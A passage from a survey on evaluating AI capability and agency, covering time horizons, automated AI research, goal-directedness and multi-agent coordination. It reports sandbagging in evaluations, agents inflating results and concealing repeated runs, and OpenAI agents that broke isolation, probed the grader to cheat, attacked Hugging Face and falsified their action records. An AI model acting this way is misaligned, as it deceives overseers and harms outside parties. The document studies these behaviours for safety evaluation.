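Deliberate underperformance is harder to deal with. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) warns that capable models may hold back in evaluations. METR has improved its automated monitors for underperformance and cheating, and has begun to study how well models can reason about tampering with a test. Scores can sometimes suggest underperformance too. A model guessing at random would have only a 0.3% chance of getting all 20 four-option questions wrong, so a score of zero suggests that the model recognised the right answers and avoided them. A model that underperformed more carefully would avoid such an improbable score.

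### Epoch AI's test of invention

Many people, including some at the leading AI companies, believe that AI systems able to improve themselves could be extremely dangerous, so the ability to do AI research independently is a capability of concern. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of one part of this ability, inventing a training method.

The test compares AI agents with the human researchers who developed Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method described in a recent paper that trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper, each received 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new method that would beat a strong existing one. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one specialised chip. Owen and Bye measured success as a share of SDPO's improvement over the existing method. For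 example, if the existing method scored 50 points and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the improvement.

Each design choice removed an explanation for a good score other than the ability to invent:

| Design choice | Explanation it ruled out |
|---|---|
| The agents had to find, build and test an idea themselves | Knowing about AI research, or only being able to write code |
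| The paper was not in their training data | Remembering SDPO |
| They had no internet access | Looking SDPO up |
| They had to beat a strong existing method | Improving on a method that was easy to beat |
| Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times | Gaining accuracy by training for longer |
| Owen and Bye read the agents' records and excluded repeated runs | Presenting luck as progress |

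On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and the figure dropped to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores at similar times and counted only legitimate improvements. Even this gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol could copy. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents had also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. If a new method is no better than the existing one, and its scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will still beat the existing method's mean score by about 1.5 points on average. Fable 5's records describe its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the repetitions only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Owen and Bye could not tell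 whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Anyone relying on the write-ups alone would have overestimated both models.

#### Models that already knew the method

By the time Epoch AI published the results, newer models were available whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not mention SDPO when describing its method, but it had searched the code it was given for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO, gave up after several negative results, and presented a different change as its main innovation, which contributed little to its score.

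Memory explains most of Astra's score, so the score is not evidence that Astra can invent a training method. The newer models' failure to match SDPO is still informative, because they knew the answer and could not fully implement it. Fable 5 could not fully implement it either when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks.

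#### How much the failures show

Each agent had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, so a lack of resources is not an obvious explanation for the failures. The agents are also unlikely to have underperformed on purpose, because a model that is holding back has no reason to inflate its score.

However, the test covers only one invention, and the comparison is demanding because SDPO is a published success, while many human research projects produce nothing worth publishing. A group of researchers with the same budget and starting point would be a fairer comparison. But according to METR (2026), most of the few high-quality benchmarks for improving training algorithms have no human baseline, or have one that covers only 8 or 40 hours of work.

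A model can also speed up research without inventing anything on its own. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a November 2026 METR study that found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. This is compatible with Epoch AI's results, since its test required agents to work without human help.

### METR's time horizon

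METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes with 50% probability. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR measured time horizons on 228 software tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier.

About four software engineers typically attempted each task. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few valid human results and used an expert's figure instead. Each model then attempted the tasks several times, and a program graded the results.

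METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂ t

where p is the probability of success on a task of length t, a depends on how able the model is, and b sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At p = 1/2 the left side is zero, so the horizon is

t = 2^(a/b)

For example, let a = 6 and b = 1, with t in minutes. The horizon is 2^6, or 64 minutes. The model succeeds on 88% of 16-minute tasks and on 12% of 256-minute tasks. Its success rate is 80% or higher only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less.

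*Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives the horizons of leading models up to early 2026. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. The last row comes from a summary of that update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

| Year | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
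| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

The November figure is not strictly comparable with the others because METR had added much longer tasks. Faisal reports that the horizon of the leading models now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

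#### What the horizon measures

A horizon of 12 hours means that a model can replace 12 hours of human labour, usually in far less time, not that it can work alone for 12 hours. One of the main developers of the method explains this in a January note for METR (2026).

The horizon also depends on the kind of task. The same note reports that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. In the November update, METR included tasks that require more judgement. According to Newsroom America, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

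A 50% success rate is an arbitrary threshold for dangerous capability. The rate needed may be much lower if an attacker can try again after a failure, or much higher if an operation must work the first time. METR's note estimates that measuring a horizon at 99% would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of task lengths.

There have never been many direct tests of dangerous capability. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in the range that mattered most for the leading models at the time, so one or two more successes could considerably raise a model's time horizon, which is METR's estimate of how long a task the model can complete. Most of these tasks were capture-the-flag exercises or machine-learning problems, and developers train their models on similar ones. The skill gained from that training can be real, but it may not extend to other work of the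 same length.

### A model's own result and the trend

The horizons of successive models lie close to a straight line when plotted against release date on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis. Because the release-date axis isn't logarithmic, this is exponential growth and not a power law. It is still a regularity across many models, and the line gives the same estimate for every model released on the same day, so it can't distinguish a weak one from a strong one. A measured horizon is calculated from the model's own successes and failures, and Nguyen and Fithian note that release dates play no part in the calculation.

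The trend can also change. In January 2026, the growth since 2019 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed 24 hours to allow for faster recent growth. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and Cotra wrote in March that the forecast already seemed much too low. The horizon reported in November was a working week, or about 40 hours, roughly twice what the long-run trend had implied.

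METR's time horizon trend is less sensitive than any single horizon measurement to assumptions about how long tasks take people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results with different assumptions about these human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

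An error that changes every task's length by the same factor doesn't affect the trend's slope. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR assumed, every model's horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. METR's January note describes the slope as more important than any model's exact horizon. This is true for measuring how fast the field is progressing, but to judge whether a particular model is dangerous, evaluators need that model's own results, including their margins of error.

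METR's estimates have wide margins of error. For Opus 4.5, it estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the lower end of that interval is informative, because a model at that level could do about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours.

Equal steps along the trend may not be equal steps in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for 26 AI models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were all about equally hard. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also found that a model's repeated attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60%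 if the attempts had been independent. Repeating the same tasks therefore adds less information than running new ones.

Extrapolation adds another source of error. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons that others had estimated from models' scores on a general index with data on real work inside two AI companies. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap must come from the tasks, since everyday work at a company is less clearly defined than a benchmark. The comparison therefore does not show that METR's measurements are wrong, but it is a good reason not to assume that they apply to other kinds of work.

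### Separating a specific ability from general scale

METR's tasks combine programming, machine learning and security, so a long horizon does not measure hacking ability in particular. Even a test with only hacking tasks may mostly measure a model's size and general capability. Social scientists call this a problem of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure.

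Kearns describes two classic requirements for tests of the same ability. Their scores should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a model's score on one mathematics test predicts its score on a history quiz just as accurately as it predicts its score on another mathematics test, the scores provide no evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

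Language models often fail the second requirement because larger models tend to be better at everything. Kearns cites Ilić and Gignac's analysis of 591 models, in which the average correlation between tests was 0.73 and a single general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores. In a smaller study by Burnell and colleagues, the factor that explained the most variation had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. What looks like a distinct ability in such data may therefore only reflect model size.

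One remedy is to ask how strongly two tests correlate among models of the same size. If r is the correlation between the tests, and r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with the logarithm of size, the answer is

(r − r₁·r₂) / √((1 − r₁²) · (1 − r₂²))

Suppose two hacking tests and a history quiz each have a correlation of 0.8 with size. The hacking tests have a correlation of 0.82 with each other and 0.64 with the quiz, so all three seem closely related. After correcting for size, the correlation between the hacking tests is (0.82 − 0.64)/0.36, or 0.5, and their correlation with the quiz is zero, which means only the hacking tests have something in common apart from size.

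Kearns builds this idea into a full statistical model. Size influences a few underlying abilities, and these abilities, together with measurement error, determine the test scores. Among earlier approaches, the factor models that social scientists use leave out size, and the scaling laws that computer scientists use leave out measurement error.

Kearns fitted all three kinds of model to scores from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of test results. The combined model fitted better than the factor models on measures that penalise unnecessary complexity, and the dominant factor, which had been a proxy for size, disappeared. The combined model also predicted scores on tests left out of the fit more accurately than the scaling-law approach did. These results are evidence that language models have distinct abilities that scale alone does not explain, and that researchers can estimate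 them.

The method has not yet isolated dangerous abilities, because the scores came from general tests. Kearns also warns that language models are not a random sample. Companies may release only the models that do well in their own tests, and the population of models changes quickly. The method is also harder to apply to the most capable models, because developers rarely publish their sizes.

If evaluators could apply the method to hacking, it would help them find models that are unusually good at it for their size, perhaps because someone trained them further for it. Such training may leave a model's spectrum almost unchanged (see the section on weights). But a large enough model can be dangerous even if it is only as good at hacking as expected for its size, so evaluators still need the uncorrected score to judge what a model can do.

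A high general score also cannot replace a test of the specific task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of Epoch AI's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards that apply to employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Their successors also fell short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index.

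## Tests of agency and coordination

Capability tests measure what a system can do when someone asks it to. To find out whether it pursues an aim, researchers have to change the consequences of its actions and check whether its behaviour changes in response. The mouse in the first section passed such a test by switching direction when the cheese moved.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can attribute a goal to a system if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. They compare two predictions of a system's choices. One assumes that the system chooses at random. The other assumes that it favours options with a higher expected utility, which measures how well an option serves a candidate goal:

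probability of an option ∝ e^(β · expected utility)

If β is 0, all options are equally likely, and as β grows, the best option becomes almost certain. For any average utility, this formula gives the most random behaviour that achieves it, so it assumes as little as possible about the system. MacDermott and colleagues use the β that predicts the actual choices best. For repeated choices of the same kind, the score per choice is

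average of ln(predicted probability of the chosen option) − ln(1 / number of options)

Suppose a system has two options and chooses the better one 90% of the time. The best prediction assigns that option a probability of 90%, so the first term is 0.9 · ln 0.9 + 0.1 · ln 0.1, or about −0.33. Guessing gives ln(1/2), or about −0.69, and the difference is about 0.37 nats.

| Better option chosen | Score per choice (nats) | Likelihood ratio after ten choices |
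|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 7 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 40 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 1,024 |

The last column shows how much more probable ten such choices are if the system seeks the goal than if it chooses at random. Random choice is a weak null model because the mechanical toy from the first section, which can only run to the right, also scores 0.37 if the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the experimenter puts the cheese on each side equally often, the toy's score drops to 0, while a mouse that follows the cheese keeps its score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a score may not hold under new conditions and suggest measuring it while changing the environment.

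A high score is not a sign of danger either. A thermostat that always turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm gets the maximum of 0.69 nats per decision. It would also pass the test of changed consequences in a limited way, because it responds to every change in temperature. The full measure adds up the scores of all decisions, so a thermostat that makes 1,000 decisions scores about 690 nats, while a mouse that makes one choice scores at most 0.69.

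The score also depends on which goal the researchers consider. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets a perfect score for the "goal" of performing exactly those actions, so measuring a language model against the text it writes would reveal little. If researchers overlook a system's actual goal, the score may be misleadingly low. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this definition, among others, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The choice of goal is a judgement, but once researchers have stated it, others can repeat the measurement and try to refute the result.

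### Ability and effort in language models

A system may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it does not use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with the formula

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Two random blocks would give a tower of 15 cm on average, and the model builds one of 16 cm. If it was capable of building one of 17 cm, it scores 0.5. A weaker model that was capable of only 16 cm scores 1 for the same tower.

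Everitt and colleagues tested each part of the task separately to find out what a model's abilities would allow it to achieve. In the tower task, the model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. They first recorded how accurately the model estimated a single block's height when that was its only job. They then simulated a builder that made errors of this size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

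Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks with three to five blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before going ahead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1.

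The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of each model. Strong ability did not guarantee a high score. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a prescribed set of towers, but no better than other models when it also had to plan the towers. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

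These results depend on the assumption that a model tries harder on a short subtask than on a long task. If it holds back on both, the test underestimates its abilities and its score is too high. The score also covers only the goal in the instructions. A model that stops measuring early might be pursuing another goal from its training, such as finishing quickly. All eight models are from early 2025 or before, so the rankings are weak evidence about current systems, but the method still applies.

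*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests an agent under changed conditions. The agent coped well with changes that left a task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. Such changes help to distinguish an agent that is pursuing a goal from one that is reacting to something that usually accompanies the goal.

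### World models

An agent that pursues distant goals presumably needs to know what its actions lead to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved this under certain conditions in *General agents contain world models*. They define a world model as the approximate probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state.

The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal can consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence, or offer a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then work out each probability P with an error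 of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the proof, the agent makes a series of either-or choices. Suppose an agent on ice moves in the intended direction 75% of the time. A researcher asks it to make 100 attempts and to commit in advance to one of two results: at most k successful moves, or more than k. A competent agent picks the more likely result, so it switches from the second to the first when k reaches about 75. The researcher can therefore estimate the probability from the switching point, without looking inside the agent. With n = 101 and δ = 10%, the formula limits the error to 6.5 percentage points. If δ is 50%, the limit rises only to 8.7 points.

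The finding depends on its conditions, because Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without a world model. But in an experiment with 20 states and five actions, their method still worked for agents that failed completely at some goals. The average error was low and fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

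*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or cannot see the whole state, provided that δ is below 50%. Oddly, an agent that sees nothing can satisfy the conditions by choosing the more likely goal and then moving at random, and it may achieve the goal without detecting that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result could fail if the agent also had to achieve the goal quickly.

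The theorem shows that a generally competent agent must have a world model, but not everything with a world model is such an agent. A weather simulation, for example, contains a detailed world model but pursues no goal. Finding a world model inside a network is therefore weak evidence of agency. Its absence would be more informative, because it would rule out reliable pursuit of long sequences of goals in that environment. Richens and colleagues add that their proof does not show that the agent uses its world model to plan.

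### Messages that change what others do

Testing for coordination in a group of agents means checking whether one agent's message changes what another agent does. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where a message is related to what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, where the message influences the receiver. An agent that always announces its next move correctly shows positive signalling, even if its messages have no effect on other agents.

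Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to play a simple game. In each round, both agents saw a new set of rewards, exchanged messages and chose an action. The messages looked meaningful because they carried information about the sender's next action. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, so the agents could not communicate. The table gives the mutual information between an agent's original message and its own next action.

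| Actions available to each agent | Messages delivered | Messages replaced | Separate networks for messages and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

The apparent signals were just as strong when no agent could receive them. They arose because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its messages and actions. When Lowe and colleagues gave each agent a separate network for messages, the relation between messages and actions almost disappeared.

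They test listening directly by changing only the message and checking whether the receiver's action changes. Changing the message had almost no effect in 89% of rounds of the two-action game and 99.9% of rounds of the eight-action game. The receivers could already predict the other agent's action from the rewards, so they learned little from the messages. Similarly, a reciprocity rate on Moltbook measures how often agents reply to each other, but not whether the replies change what they do.

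### Coordination without messages

Agents can also coordinate without exchanging messages. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten agents guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't see each other's guesses or know the size of the group. If they all react the same way, the total keeps jumping from one side of the target to the other, so they need to take different roles.

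Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several variables provide together but not separately. Suppose a lamp lights up whenever two coins show the same side. One coin alone does not help to predict the lamp, but both together determine it, so the whole bit of information is synergy. Two agents that always make the same guess provide the same information twice, which is redundancy. One of Riedl's measures is

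I(group error now; group error next) − sum of I(agent's guess now; group error next)

where I is mutual information and the sum covers all agents. A positive value means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do in total. Redundancy lowers the value, because the sum counts the same information several times.

Small samples can produce positive values by chance, so Riedl compared the results with data shuffled in two ways. The first removed any stable roles by mixing up which agent had made which guess. The second shifted the agents' guesses in time relative to each other, which removed the coordination between agents but kept each agent's own pattern.

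The experiment tested 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first contained only the rules. The second also gave each agent a personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. Riedl found evidence of synergy with all three prompts. Only about 3.5% of the groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, but the combined p-value was below 10^−16. The evidence therefore comes from combining the groups' results and does not establish synergy in a typical group.

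The instruction to think about others had a clearer effect on alignment, which Riedl measured by how well the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error. This measure was significantly above zero with the third prompt (p = 3.5 × 10^−14) and close to zero with the other two. The groups differed only in their prompts, so the comparison shows that the prompt caused the change. But success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts, and synergy and redundancy predicted success only in combination.

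*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends tests of this kind before anyone describes a group of agents as more than the sum of its parts. These tests provide much more specific evidence than a heavy tail in a group's activity. But Riedl warns that synergy does not imply sophisticated thinking, since it also arises in simple models of contagion.

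### The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent has to retrieve a secret text. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual runs, which contain the agents' actions and written reasoning.

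#### Coordination

The messages showed that agents assigned work to each other. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the total on the board while it was active. Records of individual runs showed that other agents accepted the work and passed parts of it on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to this agent. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

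Agents also changed course because of what they read. After one agent confirmed and posted a first result against Hugging Face, hundreds dropped other projects to join the attack. Redwood Research, which published the same report, counts 533 agents active on the board at the time and says over 90% of them quickly took part. Some agents ran experiments for the group that risked their own chance of completing their task, and sometimes ruined it.

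This is evidence of positive listening, although nobody altered the messages at random as Lowe and colleagues did. Agents based on the same models and stuck on similar tasks might have had similar ideas independently. That could explain why many wanted to cheat, but not why particular agents carried out assignments addressed to them or gave up their own runs when another agent asked.

#### Motive

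The first public explanation, from OpenAI, was that the agents were trying to steal solutions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeated this account. METR concluded instead that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the program that graded the tasks worked.

Many of the agents were correctly confident that their tasks were impossible because of errors in the test. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the secret texts without completing the tasks. They could have submitted these texts as answers, but they held back because they believed that the grader would read the record of their actions and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. They warned newcomers not to look at their answers, so that the records would stay clean.

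As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented this check, and the agents could have cheated successfully with the answers they had. The agents therefore acted on the consequences they expected rather than the real ones. This is stronger evidence of agency than the size or pace of the activity, since about 1,200 busy agents could send as many messages without a shared aim.

Most agents that joined the attack recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. According to METR, they joined because they thought it would help the group's attempts to cheat and because they tended to help their "peers". *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* (the version on the forum LessWrong) reports that at least one agent refused and called the activity malicious.

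### Written reasoning as evidence

METR's conclusion about motive relies heavily on what the agents wrote before they acted. Such reasoning can reveal a plan that no single action would show, and these agents often openly stated an intention to deceive the grader. But a model's written reasoning does not always determine what it does. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should measure the blocks again and then did not. The reasoning can also omit a consideration that affected the model's choice or include one that had no effect.

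The records were not fully reliable. At least 20% of the agents in the data showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records contained successful falsifications, all of them small. The agents showed little interest in changing their written reasoning, and one wondered whether anyone recorded it. That makes the reasoning more credible in this case, because agents that expected someone to read it would have more reason to hide their aims.

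The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data covered only agents that had used the message board, so they cannot explain why the great majority of agents never joined it. OpenAI set the period they investigated, which excluded a later break-in to its own systems, and allowed them to publish only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its own 37-page account on the same day and that METR had not seen it in advance.

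The explanation is still well supported, because the reasoning agrees with the messages and with the agents' decision not to submit answers they already had. Researchers could test it further by rerunning the tasks in a secure copy of the environment and telling half of the agents, truthfully, that the grader checks only the answer. If METR is right, those agents should submit the answers they have and stop investigating how the grader works, while the others continue.
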